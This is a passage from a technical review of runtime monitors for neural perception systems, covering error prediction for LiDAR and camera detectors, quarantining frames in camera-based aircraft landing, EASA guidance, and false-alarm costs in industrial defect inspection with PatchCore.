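|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder output | 0.842 | 0.920 | 54.3 |
| Middle of the backbone | 0.837 | 0.933 | 9.4 |
| Last backbone layer | 0.804 | 0.892 | 5.0 |
| All three | 0.831 | 0.929 | 4.9 |

The encoder output and the middle layer both beat the last layer on both datasets, by 0.03 to 0.04 AUROC. They performed about equally well, but the encoder's larger grid took almost six times as long to process. When combining all three, Yatbaz and colleagues shrank the larger grids first, which explains the short running time and may have reduced accuracy somewhat.

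These AUROCs may overstate how well the monitor would work in traffic. A crowded frame nearly always contains an object the detector missed, such as a distant parked car, so a monitor could score well just by recognising crowded frames.

A second 2024 paper, *Integrity Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues), counted missed objects only if they were inside an ellipse around the car, 50 metres long and 20 metres wide. A monitor on the last backbone layer had an AUROC of 0.770 on NuScenes, compared with 0.892 when misses anywhere counted. On KITTI, the AUROC was slightly higher with the ellipse, at 0.835, so a narrower target doesn't always make the task harder. The team also tried cropping the point cloud to the ellipse and running it through a copy of the network. This raised the AUROC to 0.809 on NuScenes but lowered it to 0.738 on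 KITTI, and it required a second pass through most of the detector.

### Layer attention for camera detectors

Camera images lack the empty space of a point cloud, so the advantage of early layers might not carry over. In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026), from the car supplier Aumovio and the Technical University of Munich, tested a monitor on camera detectors. The monitor learns how much weight to give each layer. It builds on the work of Yatbaz's team and also learns from frames with missed objects.

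The monitor averages each channel over the image at each of the four stages of a ResNet-50 backbone. It converts the averages from each stage into a list, with all four lists the same length, and passes the lists to a small transformer. The transformer uses attention to compute a weight for each list from its content, then combines the weighted lists into a single prediction. The table compares the monitor's AUROC with that of a monitor that uses only the last stage.

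| Dataset and detector | Last stage only | Four stages with attention |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 0.891 | 0.912 |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.793 | 0.842 |
| BDD100K, DETR | 0.774 | 0.805 |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.697 | 0.716 |

Attention accounts for only part of the gain. In the KITTI test with Faster R-CNN, weighting the four stages equally already gave an AUROC of 0.820. A higher AUROC didn't guarantee fewer missed errors at the chosen threshold. With DETR on KITTI, the attention monitor missed 21 per cent of the error frames, compared with 6 per cent for the last-stage monitor.

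With Faster R-CNN, the second stage received half the weight on KITTI, and the third received about two thirds on BDD100K. The first stage received almost none on either dataset. Keser and Knoll suggest that deeper features cope better with BDD100K's varied weather and lighting.

This seems to contradict the LiDAR results, but the two monitors also process activations differently. Keser and Knoll average each channel over the whole image, which erases the trace of a small object in an early layer, while Yatbaz and colleagues keep the spatial grid. A fair comparison of cameras and LiDAR would have to process the activations the same way for both.

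Some of the alarms counted as false may have been correct. Keser and Knoll show a KITTI frame in which the detector correctly found distant vehicles that the annotators had not marked. The monitor predicted an error, and this counted as a false alarm because the labels contained no missed object. Such incomplete labels add noise to both the training and the test results.

### How TRIM works

*TRIM*, which Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati published in October 2026, returns to LiDAR and adds memory of recent frames. A pedestrian who walks behind a parked van disappears from view over several frames, so the change in activations across those frames might predict a missed detection better than the activations from any single frame.

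The monitor takes activations from three points in a CenterPoint detector, whose weights stay fixed. Block 0, early in the backbone, has 128 channels. Block 1, which comes after the grid is shrunk, has 256 channels. The neck, which enlarges the features again before the detector predicts boxes, also has 256 channels.

For each channel, TRIM reduces the grid of activations to five numbers: the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum, and the 5th and 95th percentiles. Suppose a channel has 100 grid positions, and a small object raises three of them to 6, 8 and 10 while the rest stay at zero. The mean is 0.24, the standard deviation about 1.4 and the maximum 10, and both percentiles are zero. The maximum preserves the strong response to the object, but the five numbers don't include the object's position.

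The 640 channels give 3,200 numbers per frame. TRIM scales the list from each of the three points to unit length, so that no point dominates because its values are larger. A small network then compresses each frame's list to 128 numbers and applies two convolutions across the current frame and the three before it, which span 1.5 seconds. The network outputs a probability that the current frame contains a missed object.

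The training labels cover only a corridor extending 50 metres ahead of the car and 5.5 metres to each side. A frame counts as an error if the detector places no box of the right class within 3 metres of a road user in the corridor. The test used 150 NuScenes scenes that were not used in training, so the monitor could not benefit from having seen near-identical neighbouring frames.

The table shows results with four frames for different combinations of the three points.

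| Activations used | AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Block 0 | 0.661 | 0.838 |
| Block 1 | 0.694 | 0.805 |
| Neck | 0.637 | 0.898 |
| Block 0 and block 1 | 0.704 | 0.759 |
| All three | 0.692 | 0.827 |

The two backbone blocks without the neck gave the best result. With one frame, the same two blocks reached an AUROC of 0.686 and a false-positive rate of 0.818, so the extra frames helped a little. Used alone, block 0 did worse than block 1, which suggests the middle of the backbone matters more than its earliest part. Longer histories of up to eight frames, tested with all three points, barely changed the AUROC.

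The study also tested whether training on labelled errors helps. A nearest-neighbour monitor that measured the distance to error-free training frames reached an AUROC of 0.617. A network trained on labelled errors, using the same three points and a single frame, reached 0.679. The detector's highest confidence in each frame did worse than chance when low values were treated as a sign of error, with an AUROC of 0.436. This is probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects, at least one of which the detector finds with high confidence.

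TRIM's AUROC is far below the 0.933 that the 2024 monitor reached with the same detector and dataset, but the two tests define an error differently, and TRIM considers only the corridor ahead. TRIM also replaces the full activation grids with summary statistics. In the 2024 tests, replacing the last layer's full grid with similar statistics lowered the AUROC on NuScenes from 0.892 to 0.732. In return, TRIM needs little computation. Its temporal network takes 0.16 milliseconds per frame on an ordinary processor, not counting the time to extract and summarize the activations.

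### A stop signal or one input among several

The test set contains 6,019 frames, of which 918 are errors and 5,101 are not. The table shows the best version's false-positive rates as approximate counts.

| Recall | Errors caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 459 | 1,220 | 27% |
| 80% | 734 | 2,560 | 22% |
| 90% | 826 | 3,270 | 20% |
| 95% | 872 | 3,870 | 18% |

At 95 per cent recall, TRIM catches about 872 errors and raises about 3,870 false alarms, so about 18 per cent of its alarms are correct. Picking frames at random would give about 15 per cent, the base rate. The test frames cover about 50 minutes of driving at two frames a second, so TRIM raises more than one false alarm per second. A car that braked at every alarm could hardly drive and would endanger the traffic behind it. At 50 per cent recall, the monitor would still raise about 24 false alarms a minute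 and would miss half of the errors.

The absence of an alarm is more informative. At 95 per cent recall, TRIM raises no alarm on about 1,280 frames, and only 46 of these (under 4 per cent) contain an error, compared with 15 per cent of all frames. A car could use this to decide when to skip a resource-intensive extra check, but could do so on only about a fifth of frames.

TRIM could also be combined with other evidence of an error. Suppose a camera detector sometimes reports a road user where the LiDAR detector has no box, and this disagreement is ten times as likely on error frames as on others. At the test set's base rate, a disagreement alone would mean a 64 per cent chance of an error. With TRIM's threshold set at 50 per cent recall, an alarm would raise this to 79 per cent, and no alarm would lower it to 54 per cent. This calculation assumes that the two signals are independent given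 whether the frame contains an error, but a crowded street could easily trigger both. The TRIM paper also recommends the monitor as a lightweight supplement to other checks, not as an alarm on its own.

Waiting for several alarms in a row, as a voting scheme does, may not help much, because consecutive frames share most of their content. TRIM predicted errors half a second ahead about as well as current ones, but this may partly be because an object missed now is often still missed half a second later. An alarm covers the whole corridor without showing where the missed object is, so the car can't use it to re-examine part of the scene or steer around the object.

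## Quarantining frames: the case of vision-based landing

An alarm prevents harm only if the system around the network can do something safer than act on the network's answer. Ferreira and colleagues note in their survey that in most monitoring studies the monitor raises a simple flag, and the studies don't investigate the response. That gap matters for an aircraft landing by camera, because the aircraft can't stop a few hundred metres from the runway and wait for a better image.

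### From an alarm to a safe outcome

Suppose an aircraft's camera takes 30 frames a second. A network finds the runway in each frame, and software calculates the aircraft's position from where the runway appears in the image. When the monitor flags a frame, the software should quarantine it, withholding the frame and the network's output from automatic use until a fallback or a person has dealt with them. The monitor has to check each frame before the output reaches the flight controls, so a slow monitor delays every frame. When a frame is quarantined, the software needs another source for the aircraft's position.

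The simplest substitute is the last position the software accepted, which it moves forward using the aircraft's measured speed and direction. The error grows with time. If the speed measurement is off by 1 metre per second, the position is off by 10 metres after ten seconds.

Old estimates expire sooner in traffic. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, consider a car whose tracking software drops a vehicle after the detector misses it nine times in a row. If the vehicle is standing still ahead, five more misses lead to a crash. At their assumed ten frames a second, the old estimate lasts 0.9 seconds and the crash follows half a second later. An object that has just come into view has no earlier estimate.

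Another sensor can supply a fresh position, but it adds equipment, weight and power use. It helps only if the same problem doesn't affect it. Fog that hides the runway from one camera also hides it from a second camera beside it. Satellite navigation works in fog, but an operator may have installed the camera for landings where satellite signals are unreliable.

Ferreira and colleagues also describe repairing the image, for example by removing haze with a second network and running the detector again. This takes extra time, and the system has to identify the fault before it can choose a repair. For objects from new classes, they advise against any response that depends on a better answer from the network.

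A pilot or driver can take over, but needs time to notice the alarm and understand the situation. The survey warns that such a handover can be hazardous when a fast reaction is needed. Stopping is safe for a taxiing aircraft but can cause a collision on a motorway. A landing aircraft can perform a go-around, in which it breaks off the approach, climbs away and tries again. This uses extra fuel and time, and if fog or an unfamiliar runway caused the alarm, the next approach will probably trigger it again.

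Engineers sometimes switch to a simpler controller that doesn't use the suspect network. Ferreira and colleagues point out that such a controller is hard to design when only a neural network can interpret the scene. An aircraft with one camera, no satellite signal, no pilot on board and little fuel may have no fallback. Withholding a doubtful frame could then do more harm than using it. The operator has to rule out this situation before the approach begins, for instance by forbidding camera landings without a second working source of position.

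The software should save each quarantined frame with the network's answer, the monitor's score and the other sensors' readings. A reviewer can't release the frame in time to help that landing, but can decide whether the alarm was correct. If the frame was normal, engineers can add it to the data they use to fit the monitor and set its threshold. If it was abnormal, they can label it and add it to the network's training data. Companies already store large numbers of frames for labelling and retraining, according to the survey.

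Both outcomes carry risks. If a reviewer releases an attacked frame by mistake, the refitted monitor may accept similar attacks. A network that learns new classes can get worse at the old ones. Retraining also changes the network's activations, so engineers have to refit any monitor that reads them. Reviewers also need a random sample of accepted frames, because frames that the monitor wrongly accepts never reach quarantine.

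### Safety gained, hazard left and availability lost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures of what a monitor does for the whole system. They compare a system that uses the network alone (f), the same system with a monitor (f, m), and an ideal system whose network never errs (f*). Each gets a safety score S and a mission score M for everything that follows a given input, up to the end of the flight or drive. The measures are averages over all inputs:

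safety gain = S(f, m) − S(f)

residual hazard = S(f*) − S(f, m)

availability cost = M(f) − M(f, m)

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored network. The gain can be negative, for example if the monitor makes a car brake sharply and unnecessarily in fast traffic.

Engineers cannot calculate every consequence of a prediction, so in practice they score labelled test images. In the simplest scoring, the safety gain is the share of all images on which the monitor catches a model error, the residual hazard is the share on which it misses one, and the availability cost is the share on which it rejects a correct prediction. This scoring assumes that every error is equally dangerous and every fallback is safe.

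Researchers can test those assumptions in a simulator by replaying the same scenario with and without the monitor. The survey describes a simulated taxiing test in which four monitors together prevented every case of a network steering the aircraft off the runway. It also cites work in which simulation revealed safety violations that tests on stored images had missed.

### Three monitors on one approach

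Dario and colleagues used the simple scoring to compare three kinds of monitor on runway detection. The detector was a small version of YOLOv5, and all the images were synthetic.

One monitor checks whether the aircraft is within the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions the system is designed for. It uses the aircraft's position and attitude, which would come from other sensors in flight, not the image. To be within the ODD, the aircraft must, for example, be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and no more than 4 degrees to either side of the approach line.

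The OOD monitor measures four properties of the pixels: brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. It flags an image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.

Only the third monitor reads activations. It is a box monitor on the last layer before the output, so the study provides no evidence about early layers. Its boxes cover the activations of correct detections, and it is meant to catch errors. The ODD and OOD monitors run before the network, and an image that either one rejects never reaches the detector.

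Dario and colleagues would put any monitor that reads activations in the same category as the box monitor, even one designed to find unusual images. They argue that an alarm based on activations doesn't show whether the image was unusual or the network misinterpreted a normal one. This objection is weaker for early layers, whose activations depend mostly on simple local patterns in the image.

The researchers removed the 36 per cent of training images that lay outside the permitted approach, then tested on 2,212 images of 79 new runways. They counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway or drew a wrong box, including any box whose overlap with the true box was less than 70 per cent of the area the two covered together. The last column of the table, calculated from the others, gives the share of alarms raised on real errors.

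| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% |
| Last-layer boxes | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% |

The detector made errors on about 20 per cent of images, so a monitor that raised alarms at random would have a precision of about 20 per cent. The ODD and OOD monitors did little better than that. (The true error rate may be slightly higher, since the detector found only 78.1 per cent of the runways and every image contained one.)

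Together, the three monitors caught 48 per cent of the errors and rejected 39 per cent of the correct answers. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught 41 per cent of the errors. Dario and colleagues take the nearly additive gains as evidence that the monitors complement each other. But monitors that flagged images independently and at random would also catch mostly different errors.

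The scoring leaves out the danger of the fallback itself. Suppose each fallback is c times as dangerous as acting on an undetected error. All three monitors together flag 40.8 per cent of images, so the net safety gain is 0.097 − 0.408c. This is positive only if c is below 0.24, which is the monitors' precision. With the last-layer boxes alone, the limit rises to 0.38. A go-around in clear weather might easily meet either limit, but an emergency stop on a motorway might not.

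Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

### When a good OOD detector adds little

The researchers also degraded the test images in five ways, each at three strengths. The table shows some of the results.

| Degradation | Errors without a monitor | OOD: gain | OOD: cost | Last-layer boxes: gain | Last-layer boxes: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur, mild | 0.246 | 0.073 | 0.267 | 0.055 | 0.082 |
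| Frosted blur, medium | 0.386 | 0.060 | 0.134 | 0.062 | 0.108 |
| Fog, strong | 0.293 | 0.281 | 0.666 | 0.080 | 0.090 |
| Gaussian noise, mild | 0.319 | 0.319 | 0.679 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Gaussian noise, strong | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.184 | 0.047 | 0.085 |

The OOD monitor flagged about 95 per cent of the images with strong fog, which is excellent recall if the aim is to detect unusual images. But the flags were almost no help in predicting which foggy images the detector would get wrong. The detector's error rate was 29.7 per cent on the flagged images and 29.3 per cent on all the images with strong fog.

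Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable in such conditions because they are rare. That is reasonable if the concern is the total number of wrongly rejected frames. If 1 per cent of frames had strong fog and the rest were like the ordinary test images, about 96 per cent of the wrongly rejected frames would be ordinary ones. Their written operating conditions also exclude fog, so rejecting a foggy frame follows the specification even when the detector is right. The ODD monitor couldn't enforce that rule because the dataset contained no weather information.

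The OOD monitor raised false alarms on 19 per cent of the ordinary test images, probably because the 22 training runways don't represent the appearance of 79 others. By comparison, it would flag at most 8 per cent of the training images if each property's range left out 1 per cent of them at each end.

The box monitor did poorly on noise. At the strongest noise level, it flagged 6 per cent of the errors but 46 per cent of the correct answers. This is probably because the monitor checks activations for each box the detector draws, so there may be nothing to check if noise makes the detector miss the runway. A landing system can partly compensate by treating a frame with no detected runway as a fault, since a runway should always be visible on the approach.

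Counting only dangerous errors can make monitors look even less useful. Salvi and colleagues tested several monitors on driving images, giving them weather, time of day and image quality as inputs instead of activations. They counted a missed object as hazardous only if it was a stopped car in the vehicle's path. The rates they reported imply that about 13 of roughly 2,300 frames contained such a miss. A neural-network monitor caught 11 of them but raised about 1,750 false alarms, so its precision was hardly above chance.

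Salvi and colleagues propose a monitor that learns readable rules. Its availability cost was only 0.03. They present this as a good balance between safety and availability, but the safety gain was zero. They argue that little hazard remained because they had already excluded the conditions in which the detector was unreliable. That argument supports restricting the operating conditions, but not adding this monitor.

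### Waiting for several alarms

A single false alarm matters less if the system acts only after several in a row. Suppose a monitor has a false-positive rate of 5 per cent per frame. If frames were independent, the probability of three normal frames in a row all raising alarms would be 0.05³, or 0.0125 per cent. At 30 frames a second, requiring three alarms in a row would reduce false alarms from 90 a minute to about one every four and a half minutes. Waiting for three frames takes 100 milliseconds, in which an aircraft flying at 70 metres per second travels 7 metres.

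However, consecutive frames are not independent. Low sun that causes a false alarm in one frame is usually still there in the next. Dario and colleagues found images of the same runway so similar that they kept each runway entirely in either the training set or the validation set. If a false alarm on one frame makes one on the next 80 per cent likely, the probability of three in a row is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 3.2 per cent, which is 256 times the figure for independent frames. If the three frames always agreed, the probability would be 5 per cent and voting would remove no false alarms.

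The loss of availability reported in the landing study is hard to interpret for the same reason. An average over single images doesn't show whether rejected frames are spread evenly across landings or concentrated in a few. At 70 metres per second, the permitted approach takes about 77 seconds and produces about 2,300 frames. If the three monitors rejected 41 per cent of them evenly, about 18 frames a second would remain, probably plenty for tracking the aircraft's position. But a runway in bright sand might exceed the brightness limit in every frame, making the camera useless for the whole landing.

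Voting can also miss brief disturbances. If a monitor has a recall of 80 per cent per frame and its misses are independent, it flags all three frames of a three-frame disturbance only 51 per cent of the time. Voting can never catch a disturbance that lasts two frames.

Engineers can measure the real false-alarm rate by running the monitor on recordings of normal approaches and counting the approaches that contain three alarms in a row. They need many approaches as well as many frames. If 300 independent approaches, with almost 700,000 frames in total, contain no such run, engineers can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 1 in 100 approaches would have one.

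The number of alarms required before a response can depend on how disruptive the response is. Software can withhold a frame as soon as the monitor flags it and use the earlier estimate, then start a go-around only if the alarms continue. Requiring agreement from a different kind of sensor can help more than waiting for another frame from the same camera, provided the two sensors don't fail for the same reasons.

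### What European aviation guidance asks

EASA set out its expectations for machine learning systems that assist people or work in a team with them in a 2024 concept paper, whose examples include a visual landing system. EASA leaves more advanced automation to a later document and says that the current one is not yet definitive or detailed guidance.

According to Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, certification guidance requires a system to supervise environmental conditions during operation and to check that operating conditions match the training distribution. The ODD and OOD monitors in the landing study only partly address these two requirements. Torens and Gupta list rain, snow, fog and lighting among the conditions that could be specified, and the study's ODD monitor checked none of them. Neither requirement, as Torens and Gupta word it, calls for a monitor to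 read activations.

According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), EASA's guidelines also require developers to demonstrate complete coverage of the ODD, which means proving that no critical gaps remain within the defined operating conditions. A monitor can't provide that proof, because it can only react to a gap once the aircraft is already in it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) adds that EASA offers little guidance on translating assumptions about the whole system into requirements for the network.

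*CoDANN II*, a joint report by EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops visual landing systems, covers OOD detection as part of the safety assessment. The same chapter discusses combining a network with conventional filtering and tracking, which can carry an earlier position estimate forward.

EASA is preparing formal rules. The Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) dates the first proposal to 10 November 2025. The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA drafted in response to the EU's AI Act and expects to maintain the current level of safety. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports a three-month consultation and a second proposal planned for 2026, which would apply the general framework to the regulations for specific areas of aviation.

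## False alarms on production lines

A factory can set aside a suspicious part more easily than an aircraft can do without a camera frame, because a jet of air can push the part into a tray while the line keeps moving. But if an inspection system checks 100,000 parts a day, even a low false-positive rate can fill the tray with good parts faster than people can check them. Manufacturers call a rejected good part a false reject, or overkill.

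Both defect detectors and runtime monitors can raise alarms on a production line. A defect detector decides whether the part is good, while a runtime monitor checks whether the inspection model is likely to be reliable on the image. Many defect detectors are anomaly detectors that engineers fit on images of good parts, so an alarm means that the new part looks different from those.

Suppose an inspection classifier is trained on good, scratched and dented parts. A scratched part should set off only a defect detector, not the monitor, because the training data included scratches. A good part under a failing lamp should set off only the monitor. A cracked part should set off both, since the training data had no cracks. The monitor's alarm doesn't show whether the part is good, so a person or a second machine has to inspect it.

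Most published tests on industrial images are of defect detectors. Many of these detectors use the same distances between activations as runtime monitors, and the calculation of false alarms is the same for both.

### How PatchCore scores a part

The clearest industrial example is PatchCore, a defect detector that needs only images of good parts. *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021) built it on an unmodified WideResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs. PatchCore reads the second and third of the network's four blocks of layers, so its results are evidence about middle layers.

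Roth and colleagues give two reasons for avoiding the last block. Its grid is coarse, so it loses the location of small details. Its features are specialised for the ImageNet classes, and features that distinguish dog breeds are of little use for inspecting a screw. When they applied PatchCore to videos of pedestrians, which resemble ImageNet photographs more closely, they switched to the third and fourth blocks.

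They also tried adding the first block, using a larger network. The AUROC for whole images fell from 0.994 to 0.992, and the AUROC for single pixels rose from 0.982 to 0.984. The early block may help locate a defect, but differences this small could easily be due to chance.

PatchCore builds its detector from images of good parts, dividing each image into overlapping patches. At every position on the second block's grid, it averages the activations over a 3-by-3 neighbourhood. It then enlarges the third block's coarser grid to match and joins the two lists of activations at each position. A 224-by-224-pixel image yields 784 lists, one per patch. PatchCore stores the lists from all the good images in a memory bank.

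According to *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), a product with 200 to 300 training images produces about 200,000 lists, too many to search quickly. PatchCore therefore keeps a subset. It repeatedly adds the patch farthest from those it has already kept, so rare kinds of normal surface stay represented. In Roth and colleagues' tests, keeping 1 per cent of the bank cut the time per image from 0.6 to 0.17 seconds and lowered the AUROC only from 0.991 to 0.990.

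For a new part, PatchCore measures the distance from each patch to its nearest neighbour in the bank and takes the largest of these distances.

PatchCore then adjusts the largest distance, d*, according to how common the matching stored patch is:

s = (1 − e^(d*) / Σ e^(d_m)) · d*

The sum runs over a small group of stored patches around the match, and d_m is the distance from the new patch to each of them. Suppose the group has three members, including the match, and d* is 5. If the other two distances are also 5, the score is about 3.3. If they are 8, the match is an isolated example of normal appearance, and the score rises to about 4.9.

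Taking the maximum patch score makes PatchCore sensitive to small defects, but it also means that any one of 784 patches can trigger a false alarm on a good part. If each normal patch had a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, and patches were independent, about 0.8 per cent of good parts would trigger an alarm. Neighbouring patches overlap, so the true figure would be lower. Even so, the false-alarm rate per patch must be far lower than the rate that is acceptable per part.

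### From MVTec AD to harder tests

Roth and colleagues' main test of PatchCore used MVTec AD, a dataset covering 15 kinds of product and material. PatchCore reached an AUROC of 0.991 and misclassified 42 of 1,725 test images when it kept a quarter of its memory bank. An ensemble of three networks raised the AUROC to 0.996.

But the test set is very different from a production line. Going by the image counts in *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay* (2025), 1,258 of the 1,725 test images show defects and 467 do not. If half of the 42 errors were false rejects, the false-positive rate would be 4.5 per cent. Roth and colleagues also counted the errors at the threshold that gave the best F1 on the test labels, and a factory would not have those labels.

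*Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues, 2025) tested PatchCore and seven other detectors on images closer to real production. The researchers, from the car-parts supplier Valeo and from Intel, set each detector's threshold so that it missed 2 per cent of defective parts, then counted the good parts it passed. The table converts PatchCore's results, again from the second and third blocks, into false rejects.

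| Dataset | AUROC | Good parts rejected when 2% of defective parts get through |
|---|---|---|
| BTAD (three industrial products) | 0.955 | 32.7% |
| SensumSODF (two kinds of pill) | 0.932 | 55.0% |
| VIADUCT (12 selected products) | 0.865 | 50.4% |
| VAD (one product, over 20 types of defect) | 0.880 | 83.5% |

On VAD, a plant that accepted this miss rate would have to reinspect more than four in five good parts. The best of the eight detectors on this measure still rejected 72.4 per cent of good parts. Even the two detectors trained on 1,000 images of real defects rejected 78.7 and 87.5 per cent.

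AUROC is a poor guide to false-reject rates. PatchCore had a higher AUROC on VAD than on VIADUCT, yet rejected far more good parts there. Doubling image width and height from 256 to 512 pixels raised PatchCore's average AUROC over 12 products only from 0.916 to 0.941, but it cut false rejects from 59.1 to 40.0 per cent.

*SuperADD* (2026), which presents a newer detector, calls the original MVTec AD benchmark largely saturated. Its successor, MVTec AD 2, has more than 8,000 images in eight scenarios, with transparent and overlapping objects, varied normal parts and extremely small defects. In *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset*, Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025) report that every method they tested had an average AU-PRO below 60 per cent. AU-PRO measures how much of each defective region the detector marks, averaged over thresholds at which it wrongly marks only a limited share of normal pixels.

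*SuperAD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an AU-PRO of 53.8 per cent for PatchCore. AU-PRO measures how accurately a detector outlines a defect, and a detector can reject the right part while marking the wrong pixels, so this score doesn't show a fall from PatchCore's earlier AUROC of 99 per cent.

PatchCore did even worse on the F1 score for pixels, at 3.7 per cent. SuperAD, which also compares patches with a memory bank but takes its features from layers 6, 12, 18 and 24 of the 24-layer DINOv2, scored 47.8 per cent. The gap was much smaller on AU-PRO, where SuperAD scored 60.5 and PatchCore 53.8. Unlike AU-PRO, F1 depends on a single threshold, so a badly placed threshold may explain much of PatchCore's low F1. Zhang and colleagues tuned SuperAD's threshold on labelled test images from the public part of the dataset, which would be hard to do on a new line with no known defects.

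Fixed cameras and uniform parts keep false alarms manageable. *Kaputt* (2025) tested detectors on a large collection in which items and poses vary widely and each item has few normal images for comparison, and no detector exceeded an AUROC of 0.57.

### Rare defects and the base rate

Benchmarks contain many abnormal images because researchers need them to measure recall, but a well-run production line produces few. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calculated how such rarity affects alarms in computer security. He imagined a site with a million log entries a day, of which 20 came from intruders. Even if the detector caught all 20 and wrongly flagged only 1 in 100,000 normal entries, a third of its alarms would be false. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000, about 98 per cent of its alarms would be false.

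The calculation is Bayes' theorem. If π is the base rate, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

A hypothetical production line takes 100,000 images a day, of which 100 are abnormal, a base rate of 0.1 per cent. A monitor with 95 per cent recall catches 95 of them.

| | 5% FPR | 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms per day | 95 | 95 |
| False alarms per day | 4,995 | about 100 |
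| Precision | 1.9% | 49% |

At the higher rate, a worker checking the alarms would find about 53 normal images for every abnormal one. Many recall figures in the monitoring literature assume a 5 per cent FPR, which this line could hardly use. To reach 90 per cent precision at the same recall, the monitor could raise at most about 11 false alarms a day, an FPR of roughly 0.01 per cent.

An engineer can often use Axelsson's argument to rule out a monitor before installing it, given only a rough base rate and a realistic false-positive rate. Improving recall hardly helps at this stage. In the example, raising it from 95 to 100 per cent would add five correct alarms, but nearly 5,000 false ones would remain.

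### When quarantine pays

A precision of 1.9 per cent isn't necessarily too low. If a missed defect could cause a brake to fail, 53 unnecessary checks might be a bargain. Let L be the loss avoided by each correct alarm and C the cost of each false one. Per image, the expected benefit is πRL and the expected cost is (1 − π)FC, so quarantine pays when

πRL > (1 − π)FC

Dividing both sides by πRC gives the break-even point:

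L/C > (1 − π)F / (πR)

For the hypothetical line at 5 per cent FPR, the right-hand side is 4,995/95, so the loss avoided must be at least about 53 times the cost of a false alarm. At 0.1 per cent FPR, it must be at least about 1.05 times that cost.

For a monitor, L has to be an average over all the abnormal images it catches, including those the inspection model would have judged correctly anyway. Quarantining those images avoids no loss. If the model would have been right on half of the caught images, the loss from each wrong answer would have to be about 105 times the cost of a false alarm.

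The example holds recall at 95 per cent, but a stricter threshold on the same monitor catches fewer abnormal images. The table below shows the size of this effect if the scores of normal and abnormal images follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced to give an AUROC of 0.991, the same as PatchCore's on MVTec AD. The last column gives the net benefit per day in units of the cost of a false alarm, assuming that each correct alarm saves 100 times that cost.

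| FPR | Recall | False alarms | Precision | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95.6% | 4,995 | 1.9% | 4,600 |
| 1% | 84.6% | 999 | 7.8% | 7,500 |
| 0.1% | 60.1% | 100 | 38% | 5,900 |
| 0.01% | 35.5% | 10 | 78% | 3,500 |

All four thresholds are better than no monitor, and the one at 1 per cent FPR is the best. Loosening it to 5 per cent catches 11 more abnormal images but adds almost 4,000 false alarms, about 365 for each extra catch. If a catch is worth only 100 false alarms, the looser threshold is worse, even though the monitor still passes the break-even test at 5 per cent. Engineers should therefore compare thresholds with one another as well as with no monitor.

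Real scores rarely follow a normal distribution in the tails, where strict thresholds lie, so a plant has to measure these rates on its own parts.

### Reinspection, scrap and stoppages

The cost of a false alarm depends on what happens to the part. Yadav (2026) writes in *Reducing False Rejects Without Adding Line Complexity* that the line usually diverts the part for someone to review, and the part often turns out to be good. It then goes back into production, or is scrapped if rework would cost too much. Yadav works for SwitchOn, which sells inspection systems, and gives no measured reject rates.

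A simple two-stage model can put these steps into the break-even formula. The automatic system is the first stage and the reviewer is the second. Let r be the cost of one review, e the chance that the reviewer wrongly scraps a good part, and v the part's value. Then a false alarm costs

C = r + ev

A correct alarm is worth less than the full damage D that a defective part would cause if it left the factory, because the reviewer has to be paid and may overlook the defect. If the reviewer recognises it with probability h,

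L = hD − r

Suppose a review takes 30 seconds of labour at $30 an hour, so r is $0.25. Suppose also that the reviewer scraps 2 per cent of good parts, each worth $5. This adds $0.10, so C is $0.35. Baitieva and colleagues, citing older research, write that human inspectors can miss up to 25 per cent of certain defects, so let h be 0.75. At 5 per cent FPR and 95 per cent recall, quarantine pays only if a defective part would cause more than about $25 of damage. At 0.1 per cent FPR, that threshold falls to about $0.82.

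Labour may be a tighter constraint than money. Reviewing 4,995 false alarms a day at 30 seconds each takes almost 42 hours, which is more than five people can do in eight-hour shifts without a break. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the daily review takes 50 minutes.

Stopping the line for each alarm is far worse. If every stop lasted two minutes, a day's 4,995 false alarms would require more than 166 hours of stoppage, and even 100 would require more than three hours. An alarm about one part should therefore divert that part and leave the line running. Stopping the line makes more sense when many consecutive parts trigger alarms, because the camera or the process has probably changed.

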